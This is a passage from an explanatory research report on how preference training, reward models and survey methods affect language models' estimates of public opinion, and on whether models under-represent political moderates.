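where β sets the strength of the penalty. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point, and a small one lets the scores dominate. The table shows how often a model would give answer A if it began equally likely to give A or B.

| Labellers who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% |

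Xiao and colleagues use the term *preference collapse* for when the model virtually disregards the minority's preference. This can happen even when the reward model has recorded that preference accurately. Without any penalty, the model would give the majority's preferred answer every time, even if the majority were only 51%.

The model's tendencies before preference training cause a separate distortion. Suppose a model initially gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, but 60% of labellers prefer B. After training, the model gives B 27% of the time at β = 1 and 94% at β = 0.1, so neither setting matches the labellers' 60%.

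Actual models may be less extreme, because developers can stop training before it reaches this end point. Xiao and colleagues also point out that reward models often fit their training data too closely, and β may then partly correct their scores. In experiments with two small language models, the trained model's preferences still differed from the reward model's at β = 1. A modified penalty reduced this mismatch by 29% in one model and 41% in the other.

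### How the middle can win

Pairwise labels can also favour moderate answers. Suppose 40% of labellers hold the left answer to a question, 20% the middle answer and 40% the right answer, and that labellers on each wing prefer the middle answer to the opposite wing's answer. When labellers compare the middle and left answers, those on the right join the moderates in choosing the middle, which wins by 60% to 40%. The middle answer beats the right answer by the same margin.

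The middle answer's score is therefore 0.41 higher than the other two scores. The table shows the result for a model that starts out giving the three answers in the same proportions as the labellers do.

| Answer | Labellers who hold it | Model at β = 1 | Model at β = 0.5 | Model at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 40% | 36% | 32% | 3% |
| Middle | 20% | 27% | 36% | 94% |
| Right | 40% | 36% | 32% | 3% |

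The silent-moderates hypothesis predicts too few moderate answers, but this model gives too many at every value of β in the table, even though everyone answered honestly. The labels record which of two answers people prefer, and many people prefer a compromise to the other side's view. A model trained on these labels can therefore overstate how common moderate views are, and the frequency of its answers is a poor guide to how many people hold each view.

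The result depends on how partisans rank the middle answer. Some may think a compromise is worse than an honest statement of the opposing view. In the example, the middle answer loses its lead once a quarter of each wing prefers the opposite wing's answer to it. If half of each wing does, the middle answer loses to each wing's answer by 40% to 60%, and at β = 0.1 the model gives the middle answer less than 1% of the time.

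In PRISM, participants gave lower ratings to answers that refused to engage and, to a lesser extent, to those in which the model disclaimed having personal opinions. People may therefore dislike evasion, but this doesn't show that they dislike compromise, since a balanced answer doesn't have to refuse anything. These features, together with length and formatting, also explained only 6% of the variation in ratings.

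### Answers that nobody offered

A moderate answer can win only if labellers are shown one. If they had to choose between a left-wing and a right-wing answer on immigration, the group in the example would split 50–50, just as it would if it contained no moderates. The labels would then lose moderate views, even though moderates took part.

Language models usually write the answers that labellers compare, and these answers can express a narrow range of values. Zhang and colleagues generated sets of four answers to everyday questions. On average, only 15% of the sets included an answer that favoured tradition and religion over secular reasoning, and 30% included one that put economic and physical security above individual freedom. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers with diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. They did not test how often a set includes a politically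 moderate answer.

They also ran a survey in which people could choose a balanced answer. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people from representative samples in five countries. Each person saw 20 prompts with four answers each: one balanced, two from opposite ends of a scale of values, and the usual response of Llama, Meta's language model. When the researchers averaged each person's choices, the scores clustered around the balanced position, though many people were well to either side.

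This average could reflect either a preference for balanced answers or choices that alternated between the two ends of the scale. Broockman found the same problem in left-right scores. The share of choices that went to balanced answers would be a better measure.

### What reward models favour

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven openly available reward models on 493 questions from Pew surveys. Each reward model scored every answer option, and Elle converted the scores into shares by dividing e^r for each option by the total for all options. Elle then compared these shares with the answers of 60 demographic groups. For each question, the agreement between a reward model and a group was

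1 − W / (N − 1),

where N is the number of options and W is the average number of steps along the answer scale that respondents would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The overall figure is the average across questions.

The reward models matched the views of people with more extreme political ideologies worse than those of most other groups. They also matched some religious groups poorly, while the closest matches included Southerners with less formal education. The seven models ranked the ideological groups in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.69, but differed much more in overall agreement. On PRISM, for which Elle used another distance measure, agreement with all respondents ranged from 0.73 for a model called Beaver to 0.93 for the larger of two Pythia models. Describing a particular group in the prompt made little difference.

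A preference for moderate answers would explain the result for ideology, but the way agreement is measured might also explain it. Suppose a reward model scores all three options on a question equally, so each gets a third. Its agreement would be 0.97 with a group that splits 30–40–30, but only about 0.63 with one that splits 80–15–5. A reward model with no preference would therefore seem closer to a divided group of moderates than to a united group of partisans. Counting how often reward models give the middle option the highest score would test more directly whether they favour it.

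Elle also argues that reward models that rank answers the same way produce the same trained model. In the formula from Xiao and colleagues, this is true only as β approaches zero. At β = 1, a score difference based on a 60–40 preference produces a very different model from one based on a 90–10 preference. The study's reward models date from 2024 or earlier and scored multiple-choice options rather than the conversational answers developers usually train them on, so newer ones may behave differently in practice.

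### Do users prefer balanced answers?

The example in which the middle wins assumes that partisans prefer a middle answer to one from the other side. Research by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall supports this for Republicans. According to Stanford's business school, they asked 24 language models 30 political questions and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the responses. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' responses as left-leaning. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models were biased towards Democratic views. Both groups saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted.

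The researchers then instructed the models to be neutral. The new answers expressed more ambivalence, and people, especially Republicans, saw less leftward slant in them. Polarization Research Lab says users were also more satisfied. Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models again.

This doesn't show that people want balance. The original answers leaned left, so the neutral ones were probably closer to Republicans' own views, which could also explain why Republicans chose them. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to offer Republicans a right-leaning answer too and see whether they still chose the neutral one. In the worked example, Republicans wouldn't choose the neutral answer, but it would still win.

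The perceived slant also suggests that preference training hasn't pulled most models to the centre of American politics. This may be because the labellers saw few moderate answers or had different politics from the American public. The models may also have started further left, and the preference data for Olmo 3, at least, contain more left-leaning than right-leaning documents.

### When labellers judge a statistic

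Labels could also affect a model's estimate of public opinion if labellers compare answers that state percentages. A labeller who doesn't look up the figure may prefer the answer that sounds right. Most Americans underestimate support for a carbon tax, for example, so they may prefer an answer that gives too low a figure.

Suppose one answer gives the true level of support, 67%, another gives 40%, and 60% of labellers prefer the second. A model that was equally likely to give either answer before training at β = 0.1 would give the wrong one 98% of the time afterwards. It would reproduce the labellers' pluralistic ignorance even though none of them had hidden an opinion. How often labellers face such a choice is unclear, and a guideline telling them to check the figure could prevent the error.

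## How can a model's picture of public opinion be measured?

To test whether a model misjudges the public, researchers get an estimate of public opinion from the model, compare it with a survey, and assume the survey is accurate. Each step can make moderates look better or worse represented than they are. An influential early study found that models trained on web text resembled moderates more than any other ideological group. This is weak evidence against the silent-moderates hypothesis, because the method tends to produce that result whatever the text contains.

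### Three ways to question a model

Suppose a survey asks when abortion should be legal and offers four answers: (A) in all cases, (B) in most cases, (C) in only a few cases and (D) never. Researchers can put this question to a model in three ways.

Researchers can read the model's *token probabilities*. They give it the question and the lettered answers, followed by the word "Answer:", and record the probability of each letter coming next. A might get 0.30, B 0.15, C 0.10 and D 0.05, with the remaining 0.40 going to words that aren't among the answers. The researchers ignore those words and rescale the rest to add up to 100%, which gives 50%, 25%, 17% and 8%. These figures show how often the model would give each answer if asked the question many times, so they measure its expressed opinion, not its estimate of public opinion. For a base model, they predict which letter would come next in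 a document containing this question.

In persona sampling, researchers describe many different people and have the model answer as each one. The resulting estimate of public opinion depends partly on which people they describe. The method can also exaggerate differences between groups. For example, if 60% of people who fit a description would choose B, a model that always gives the most likely answer will choose B every time.

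Direct estimation also produces an estimate of public opinion, but the model outputs the percentages itself, without personas. It may, however, be repeating a poll from its training data. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026), which asked GPT-4o mini for both single answers and whole distributions, describes asking for distributions as uncommon.

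Token probabilities can be badly wrong even when the prompt contains the correct percentages. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told models how often a biased coin comes up heads and asked them to flip it. The token probabilities were often far from the stated figure, but the models came much closer when they wrote out 30 flips or stated the percentages.

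The researchers also had models answer questions as members of particular groups, such as Democrats, and used the token probabilities as a rough estimate of each group's opinions. With this method, 55% of GPT-4's answers would have had to change to match the group's real ones, compared with 36% for a guess that split answers equally among the options and 23% when GPT-4 stated percentages. Personas also produced stereotypes. Models answering as Democrats said they were "very unlikely" to read a given book 13% of the time, compared with 33% for real Democrats. Such stereotypes could make a model's picture of the public too polarized even if its training text had the right share of moderates.

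A larger comparison also favours stated percentages. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods using 32 million answers from ten open models. Asking for the probability of every answer for each persona matched real groups best on three of four surveys. Token probabilities also changed a lot when the researchers reversed the order of the answers or removed their letters. For the larger models, agreement across these versions was 0.27 with token probabilities and 0.74 when the models had to pick one valid answer, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ahnert and colleagues advise against using token probabilities to simulate surveys.

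These probabilities aren't available for some newer models. For GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, *Political Plasticity* (2026) ran each query ten times at the highest *temperature*, a setting that makes unlikely answers more common. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of how often a model gives a particular answer, with a standard error of 16 percentage points if the true share is 50%. A high temperature also makes the shares of different answers more equal. At a temperature of 2, a model that would normally say yes 80% of the time says it 67% of the time.

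Refusals are another difficulty. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 at first refused 17.9% of prompts. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable ratings for only 59% of prompts that included a biography, even after retries, and failures were more common with conservative biographies than with liberal ones. If a model answered for 90% of liberal personas and 70% of conservative ones, 56% of the answers from an evenly split sample would come from liberal personas. Researchers could correct for this by weighting the answers, unless the model also refused the most conservative personas more often than other conservative ones.

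### Comparing two sets of answers

For answers that form a scale, researchers often use the *Wasserstein distance*, W, which is the average number of steps that answers must move to match, as in Elle's test of reward models. With four answers it is

W = |F₁ − G₁| + |F₂ − G₂| + |F₃ − G₃|,

where F₁ is the share of the first distribution that chose answer A, F₂ the share that chose A or B, and F₃ the share that chose A, B or C. G₁, G₂ and G₃ are the same shares for the second distribution.

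The table compares an invented population with two invented models and with an even split across all answers. *Total variation distance* is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match, regardless of how far each answer moves. *Alignment* is the agreement score Elle used, equal to 1 − W/3 for a question with four answer options.

| | A | B | C | D | W | Alignment | Total variation |
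|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% | | | |
| Model with a small middle | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 0.4 | 0.87 | 0.4 |
| Model that leans towards "legal" | 30% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 0.4 | 0.87 | 0.2 |
| Equal shares | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.1 |

For the model with a small middle, F₁, F₂ and F₃ are 40%, 50% and 60%, while the population's are 20%, 50% and 80%. The differences are 0.2, 0 and 0.2, which add up to 0.4. To match the population, 20% of the model's answers have to move from A to B and another 20% from D to C.

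The two models have the same alignment, but only one makes the error that the hypothesis predicts. The other gives the two middle answers a combined 60%, the same share as in the population. Total variation distance distinguishes the two models, but it treats a move from A to D the same as a move from A to B. Neither measure shows which answers are missing, so a test of the hypothesis should also report the share of middle answers. The last row shows that a model picking letters at random would score better than both.

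### The apparent resemblance to moderates

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) introduced the alignment score in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They compiled 1,498 questions from 15 of Pew's American Trends Panel polls into a collection called OpinionQA. They then compared the token probabilities of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The table shows how closely the four base models and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, aligned with people of different self-described ideologies.

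| | j1-grande | j1-jumbo | ada | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.805 | 0.797 | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.800 | 0.796 | 0.810 | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.810 | 0.814 | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.786 | 0.792 | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.780 | 0.785 | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.711 |

All four base models were closest to moderates, while text-davinci-003 was closest to liberals. Santurkar and colleagues suggested that the base models resembled one another because they had all learned from snapshots of the internet, and so from similar writers. OpenAI had reported that its labellers were mostly young and had college degrees, and its feedback-trained models were closest to groups with those traits. The researchers cautioned that the companies disclosed little about training, and that some models in the base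 group might have had instruction tuning.

Text-davinci-003 scored low for every group because it typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, which preference training can cause a model to do. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, but even Democrats were more divided than that.

The result for base models appears to contradict the hypothesis, because if web text hid moderates, a model that had learned only from text should resemble them least. But token probabilities without a persona measure the opinions a model expresses, not its estimate of public opinion. The differences are also small. The 0.011 gap between ada's scores for moderates and for very conservative people is equivalent to about 3% of answers moving one step on a four-answer question.

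A more basic problem is that a model could get this result without having learned from any moderates. Suppose the training text came from two camps of equal size, one splitting 60–25–10–5 across the four abortion answers and the other 5–10–25–60. A model that reproduced this mix would give A and D 32.5% each, and B and C 17.5% each. Its alignment would be 0.70 with either camp but 0.92 with moderates who split 20–30–30–20. This happens because averaging two opposed camps produces a spread of answers, as does surveying a varied group of moderates.

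### Random answers and the letter A

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, offered a simpler explanation. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, in which the US Census Bureau asks people about their lives rather than their opinions. People's true answers split much more evenly on some questions than on others. There are almost as many men as women, but the great majority of people asked whether they gave birth in the past year say no. Each base model, however, spread its answers about equally widely on nearly every question.

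The models, especially the small ones, also favoured whichever answer was labelled A. To remove this effect, the researchers asked each question with the answers in every possible order and averaged the results. They used at most 5,000 orders for questions with more than six answers, and at most 50 for OpenAI's models. Suppose a model gives "yes" 80% when it is answer A and 20% when it is answer B. The average is 50%, so the model preferred only the letter. If the two figures are 90% and 60%, the average is 75%, and a preference for "yes" remains.

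After this correction, base models of every size gave nearly equal shares to each answer on every question. Instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question, but most were no closer to the census. GPT-4 was the closest, though its answers were nearer to the census than to equal shares on only six of the 25 questions.

The researchers then returned to the Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues had used. Models generally scored higher with groups whose answers were more evenly spread. Among the ideological groups, moderates had the most evenly spread answers. People aged 65 and over had the least evenly spread answers of any age group, and widowed people had the least evenly spread of any marital group. Santurkar and colleagues had singled out these two groups as poorly represented. How evenly a group's answers were spread could therefore explain both findings, even if every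 group had written the same amount online.

Santurkar and colleagues had checked that their results held when they changed the order of the answers. This check isn't enough to support the interpretation, because the link with evenness appeared both before and after the correction. Three large chat models (Llama 2 70B Chat and two versions of Llama 3 Instruct) were exceptions before the correction.

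The general finding that these models' answers differed from Americans' still holds, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues agree with it. The base models' closeness to moderates is no longer much evidence about web text, so it neither refutes nor supports the hypothesis. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also suspect that the shift towards liberals after human feedback could be an artefact of answer order, though there is better evidence that some later models lean left.

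A base model that gives near-equal answers may still have learned something about public opinion. A model that always chose the letter A would average 50–50 on any yes-or-no question asked equally often in both answer orders, even if it could predict the real split in another format. In Meister and colleagues' coin experiment, a model's token probabilities were far from percentages that the same model could state correctly.

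### What newer models show

Larger and newer models predict people's answers better than giving every answer an equal share, at least on average. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) measured Wasserstein distances on OpinionQA for 22 groups. The distance from people's real answers was 0.178 for equal shares, 0.173 for Llama-2-7B and 0.138 for Llama-3-70B. Two samples of real people from the same group differed by 0.031, which is about as close as any model could come. Llama-2-7B therefore closed only about 3% of the gap between equal shares and this limit, and Llama-3-70B about 27%.

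*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets, on a scale where predicting equal shares for every answer scores 0 and a perfect match scores 100. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 and the best base model 15.9, while ten models scored below zero. The gap between instruction-tuned and base models is partly due to the method, because the researchers asked instruction-tuned models for percentages but read token probabilities from base models. Instruction tuning improved performance on questions where most people agreed but reduced it on questions where they were divided, which matter more for the hypothesis.

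The opinions a model expresses can be tested separately from its estimates of public opinion. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) ran OpinionQA on GPT-4.1 and found an alignment of 0.717 with liberals and 0.660 with conservatives. It gives no figure for moderates. In a separate test of 159 questions, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, GPT-4.1 chose the left-leaning answer 78% of the time when it came first and 61% when it came second. The order changed the majority choice on 18% of the questions, but the model still chose the left-leaning answer 70% of the time on average, so the lean is not just an order effect.

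A small amount of further training can change a model's alignment scores considerably. GPT-4.1's score was 0.047 higher for Democrats than for Republicans, but only 0.008 higher after training on 200 answers written from the viewpoint of right-leaning economists. These scores are therefore an unreliable guide to the balance of opinion in the pretraining text.

Averages across issues can also mislead. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) placed models on a scale for each issue, with the average strong Democrat at 0 and the average strong Republican at 1. GPT-5.4 ranged from 0.72 on one issue to −1.51 on another. Like Broockman's voters with mixed views, a model can have an unremarkable average even if its positions on individual issues are far from average. The study excluded four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, because they refused too often, gave unstable answers or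 depended too much on answer order.

Answer order remains a particular problem in small models. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answers changed the mean response of systems built on Phi-3-mini by about a fifth of the scale. The researchers therefore reversed the answers in half of their samples, which takes less computation than trying every order and keeps the answers in a natural sequence.

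### Whom the polls miss

All these tests use survey results as the correct answer, but those results depend on who agrees to take part. People with little interest in politics are less likely to agree, and lack of interest is also a likely reason why moderates write less online. If polls and web text miss the same people, a model could match the polls and still underestimate the number of moderates.

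In *Survey Nonresponse and Mass Polarization*, Cavari and Freedman (2023) examined 1,223 policy questions from 158 Pew telephone surveys conducted between 2004 and 2018. Over this period, response rates fell from about 30% to under 10%. Pollsters found it harder to reach people, but the bigger change was that far fewer of those they reached agreed to an interview. College graduates, who tend to be more engaged in politics, made up more of the sample as response rates fell.

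Cavari and Freedman measured polarization as the difference between the average Democrat's and the average Republican's answers, divided by the spread of answers. Surveys with lower response rates showed a wider gap on the economy, energy and immigration, but a narrower one on foreign affairs. Response rates had no clear relationship to the gap on civil rights or social welfare. Cavari and Freedman had expected the foreign affairs result because they thought engaged people rely more on events and non-partisan experts when they think about foreign policy.

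Response rates fell as polarization rose, so the two could be correlated only because both changed over time. *Correlation with Time Explains the Relationship between Survey Nonresponse and Mass Polarization* (Mellon and Prosser, 2021) raised this objection to Cavari and Freedman's earlier work. The relationship remains in the later analysis, which allows for a steady trend over time. But time and polarization were correlated at 0.93 or more in every policy area, so it is hard to separate their effects with confidence.

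There is also evidence that the polarization is real. Rice University's *Are American voters really as polarized as they seem?* reports that Matthew Tyler and Shanto Iyengar checked the American National Election Studies, whose response rate has fallen from as high as 80% to below 50%. They concluded that Americans are as polarized as the surveys suggest. However, they studied feelings about the parties, whereas Cavari and Freedman studied opinions on policies. Neither study shows how many moderates the polls miss, because the gap between party averages can widen without fewer people giving middle answers.

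Weighting solves only part of the problem. Pollsters give more weight to people from groups that are underrepresented in the sample, such as those without degrees, assuming that people who answer resemble those in their group who don't. The Niskanen Center describes a study of 2020 polls in which Democrats were more willing to be interviewed than Republicans and especially independents. The usual corrections failed because the partisans who answered did not represent those who refused. Bailey (2025) points out in *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments* that ordinary weighting can't fix nonresponse that depends on the opinion a survey is measuring.

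Suppose that moderates are half of every demographic group, and that 6% of them answer a poll, compared with 9% of everyone else. Moderates will then make up 40% of the respondents, and weighting by age or education won't change this. A model that estimated 40% would get a perfect score against this poll, although its estimate was 10 points too low. The poll's bias would hide part of the error that the hypothesis predicts. OpinionQA comes from Pew's panel of regular respondents, not from telephone polls, so any such bias there may differ in size.

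### Offering a middle answer

The share of respondents who appear neutral also depends on whether the survey offers a neutral option. *The Effects of Offering a Middle Response Option with Opinion Questions* (Kalton, Roberts and Holt, 1980) reports six experiments that offered a neutral option to a random half of the respondents. Offering it substantially increased the number of neutral answers. *Effect of Branching Middle Responses in Dichotomous Polar Scales in Web Surveys* (Suzer Gurtekin, 2022) reports that between 11% and 49% of respondents in telephone surveys would choose a middle answer if the interviewer offered one but wouldn't volunteer it.

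Many of Pew's scales have four answers and no midpoint, so a moderate has to choose a side. A model could match the results perfectly and still miss that some people who answered "somewhat" were in the middle. *Scale-Sensitive Response Behavior* quotes a review that says most researchers recommend a middle option to avoid forcing moderates into another category.

But people also choose the middle for other reasons. *Middle alternatives revisited* (Sturgis, 2012) reports a study that asked people who had chosen the midpoint what they meant. The vast majority had no opinion and had used the midpoint as a "face-saving" way to say so. Surprisingly, people who expressed more interest in the topic were more likely to do this. Martinsson (2021) also found that many people chose the midpoint because they knew little about an issue or thought it unimportant. Adding a "don't know" option reduced the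 problem less than many researchers expect, and it left the balance between support and opposition much the same.

The effect on a test of the hypothesis could be large. Suppose that 30% of respondents choose the midpoint, but four-fifths of them have no opinion. Then only 6% of respondents hold a middle position, or about 8% of those with an opinion. A model's estimate of 8% would be correct for people with opinions, but compared with the survey's 30%, it would seem to leave out most moderates.

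## Do models misjudge where the majority stands?

Language models often misjudge public opinion, but most of the errors researchers have measured are not the ones the silent-moderates hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis predicts that models will give too few middle answers, overstate the spread of opinion, and shift the average only where one camp is louder than the other. Several studies have found shifted averages, some by more than 20 points. The estimated spread is slightly too wide when a model states percentages, and far too narrow when it answers as a series of individual people described to it. Few studies report the share of middle answers, which would be the most direct test.

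### Favourability in the 2024 election

During the 2024 US presidential campaign, researchers asked a dozen AI systems the same election questions almost every day. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compared some of the answers with five national polls. Each system had to predict what percentage of exit-poll respondents would report a favourable opinion of Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, what percentage would report an unfavourable one, and what percentage would give no answer. Nine configurations gave usable answers about Harris, including some that were the same model with and without web access.

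All nine models overstated Harris's favourability on average. The median estimate was about 60%, 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o put her above 80%. Errors for Trump were smaller. The estimates were typically 5 to 8 points below Quinnipiac's and Gallup's figures but above those of the other three polls. Who was polled may explain some of the difference, since exit polls question voters and three of the five polls sampled all adults, but it is unlikely to explain a 30-point error.

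This tests only the prediction about the average, because the question has no middle answer. If Democrats had simply been louder in the training text, Trump should have looked less popular than he was, but the estimates do not consistently show that. The figures for the two candidates are also hard to reconcile. If a model put Harris at 80% and Trump at 45%, at least 25% of voters would have to like both, which is implausible for that election. The two figures therefore don't seem to come from a single distorted picture of the electorate.

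Parikh and colleagues suggest that the models had less information about Harris, who became the candidate only months before the election, than about Trump, whose popularity journalists had covered for a decade. Web access, which should have filled that gap, did not reliably help. Configurations with web access changed their answers more often and mostly kept the same bias. Gemini 1.0 Pro with web access was one of the two most accurate, but the version without it refused to answer, so there is no way to tell whether web access improved its accuracy. Claude 3 Haiku refused the question about Harris but answered the one about Trump. If cautious models refuse more often, the nine that remained may be more prone to overconfident figures than models in general.

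The models sometimes gave a realistic figure. On 23 September 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted 42% favourable and 51% unfavourable for Harris, and cited current polling trends. The answer is consistent with models learning about the public from reports of polls as well as from people's opinions, although a model's explanation does not prove how it produced a number.

### Estimates on 84 policy questions

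In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier tested GPT-4o mini on 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults. They sorted respondents into 20 groups by race, gender and self-described ideology, such as white liberal women. They tried direct estimation and persona sampling, in which the model answered each question 20 times as a member of each group.

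Direct estimation came closer than persona sampling to the group's average answer in 72.7% of the 1,680 question-group combinations. It also estimated the spread of answers much more accurately. Its standard deviation was 0.042 too high on average, while that of persona sampling was 0.423 too low, mainly because the model often gave the same answer all 20 times.

Direct estimation slightly overstated the spread of answers, as the hypothesis predicts, but missing moderates need not be the cause. Some of the questions had only two answers, so the spread depended entirely on how the group split between them. If 90% of a group supports a policy and the model says 80%, the standard deviation rises from 0.30 to 0.40, even though there is no middle answer to leave out. A model will make this error if its estimates lean towards 50%, as people's do when they are unsure of a percentage. The average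 also conceals large errors in both directions, with estimated standard deviations for single questions and groups ranging from 0.42 too low to 0.59 too high.

The model predicted the average opinion of moderates best. Its error was larger than for moderates by about 1 percentage point of the answer scale for liberal and very liberal groups, 5 points for conservative groups and 6.5 points for very conservative ones. This pattern is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the hypothesis, in which a model should be least accurate about the people who write least.

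However, moderates may just be easier to guess. A model that always answered 50% would be off by 5 points for a group with 55% support and by 35 points for a group with 15% support. When Gong and colleagues compared whole distributions instead of averages, the model fitted very liberal groups about as well as moderates, and still fitted conservatives worst. A shortage of conservative text would explain that pattern better than a shortage of moderate text.

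Published summaries of the survey results may also have helped GPT-4o mini, since the survey came out in March 2023 and the model's training data ran to October of that year.

### Why simulated people agree too much

In 2024, the political scientist James Bisbee and his co-authors compared ChatGPT's simulated answers with real ones from the American National Election Studies. According to Li, Li and Qiu's *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025), the averages were similar, but the simulated answers varied too little. The links between people's traits and their opinions were also often wrong, and some were reversed.

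Li and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for the lack of variety. Suppose that a share pᵢ of a group holds opinion i, and that a model answering as a member of the group gives opinion i with probability qᵢ. The chance that its answer matches that of a randomly chosen member is

p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ.

This sum is at most the share of the most common opinion, and it reaches that limit if the model always gives that opinion. In a group that splits 60–40, a model that always gives the majority's answer will match 60% of members, while one that reproduces the split will match only 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. Guessing individuals' opinions well is therefore a different goal from representing the group well. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that these changes can worsen the fit to the overall distribution.

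Li and colleagues attribute the problem to training that rewards accuracy. That description fits preference training better than pretraining, which rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its training text.

To measure the effect, the researchers described 395 kinds of people to GPT-4 by sex, race, education and religion, and asked each one a question about abortion from the 2020 American National Election Studies. GPT-4 put more than 95% of its probability on one answer for 80% of the groups. In the survey, only 40% of the groups agreed that strongly, and even this figure is probably too high. The survey had about 6,500 respondents, or 16 per group on average, and a group with two or three members can easily be unanimous by chance. On a question about unauthorized immigrants, GPT-4 put nearly all of its probability on one answer for almost every group, while only 30% of the groups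 in the survey were nearly unanimous.

If a model understates the variety of opinion within groups, its estimate of the whole public can leave out the middle. The table shows an invented question on which the middle answer is the most common in the country but not in either party.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Republicans | 25% | 35% | 40% |
| Public, half from each party | 32.5% | 35% | 32.5% |
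| Estimate if every persona gives its party's most common answer | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The estimate contains no moderates, even though the model could have learned the exact figures for both parties. A researcher who saw only the last row might blame silent moderates for an error the method produced. If the middle answer had been the most common one in each party, every persona would have chosen it, and the estimate would have been 100% moderates.

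GPT-4's picture of the American majority on abortion similarly changed with how much the researchers told it about each person. When they described people by sex, race and education, its main answer was that abortion should always be a woman's choice. When they added religion, its main answer became that the law should allow abortion only after rape or incest or to save the woman's life. In the survey, about 50% of respondents chose the first answer and 23% the second.

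### How far apart the parties look

The same method also tends to exaggerate differences between groups. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models on the US General Social Survey and on the World Values Survey in 63 countries. They calculated how much of the variation in answers a trait such as political views explains, from 0% (no relationship) to 100% (everyone in a group gives the same answer, and the groups differ). Political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' answers about gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% for people and up to 67% for the models. The larger models were no better than the smaller ones.

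The researchers also had the models give a probability for each answer instead of a single choice. This brought the models' overall distribution of American answers very close to the real one. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions and 1 is the maximum difference, the models scored between 0.011 and 0.023, compared with 0.056 to 0.090 for single choices. But they still exaggerated how much people's traits influence their answers. A model can be nearly right about the country as a whole and still describe its parties as far more uniform and distinct than they are, which is a form of false polarization.

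Models don't exaggerate every gap between the parties. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) examined how Democrats and Republicans rate each other on traits such as morality and intelligence. In the survey, Democrats rated their own party 1.63 points higher than Republicans rated it. Among partisans simulated with GPT-4o, the gap was only 1.26 points. But the simulated answers varied so little within each party that this gap equalled 3.6 standard deviations, compared with 2.2 among real people. If the answers followed bell curves, the two parties' ratings would overlap by about 27% in the survey and 7% in the simulation.

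The pattern was similar for beliefs about which party would subvert democracy to gain an advantage. In one comparison, the simulated gap was 0.460, close to the 0.445 among people, but it equaled 3.6 standard deviations instead of 1.9. For the trait ratings, Kang and colleagues found that the GPT-4o partisans rarely chose extreme answers such as "a lot more moral". The simulated parties therefore had both too few extremists and too little overlap.

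Base models could also understate polarization. When the researchers gave Mistral Small a short list of each person's traits, the 1.63-point gap shrank to 0.05. Long life stories written as interviews raised it to 1.02. A test with one model and one style of prompt is therefore a poor guide to whether language models in general overstate polarization.

In *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026), two Llama models and Qwen2.5 72B generated people's social contacts. They gave Democratic voters too many contacts with Democrats and Republican voters too few. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a survey of 500 partisans found that Democrats greatly underestimated how much Republicans care about buying environmentally friendly products. The answers of a chatbot responding as a Republican were much more accurate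 than the Democrats' own beliefs, so even a distorted model may correct someone whose view is more distorted.

A model may also be able to predict what people *think* the majority believes. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) reports that models can do this for countries around the world. Americans put support for a carbon tax at 37%, when it is about 67%. Researchers could ask a model separately for the actual and perceived levels of support. If it gave 37% as the actual level, it would be repeating the public's mistake.

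### Moderate on average

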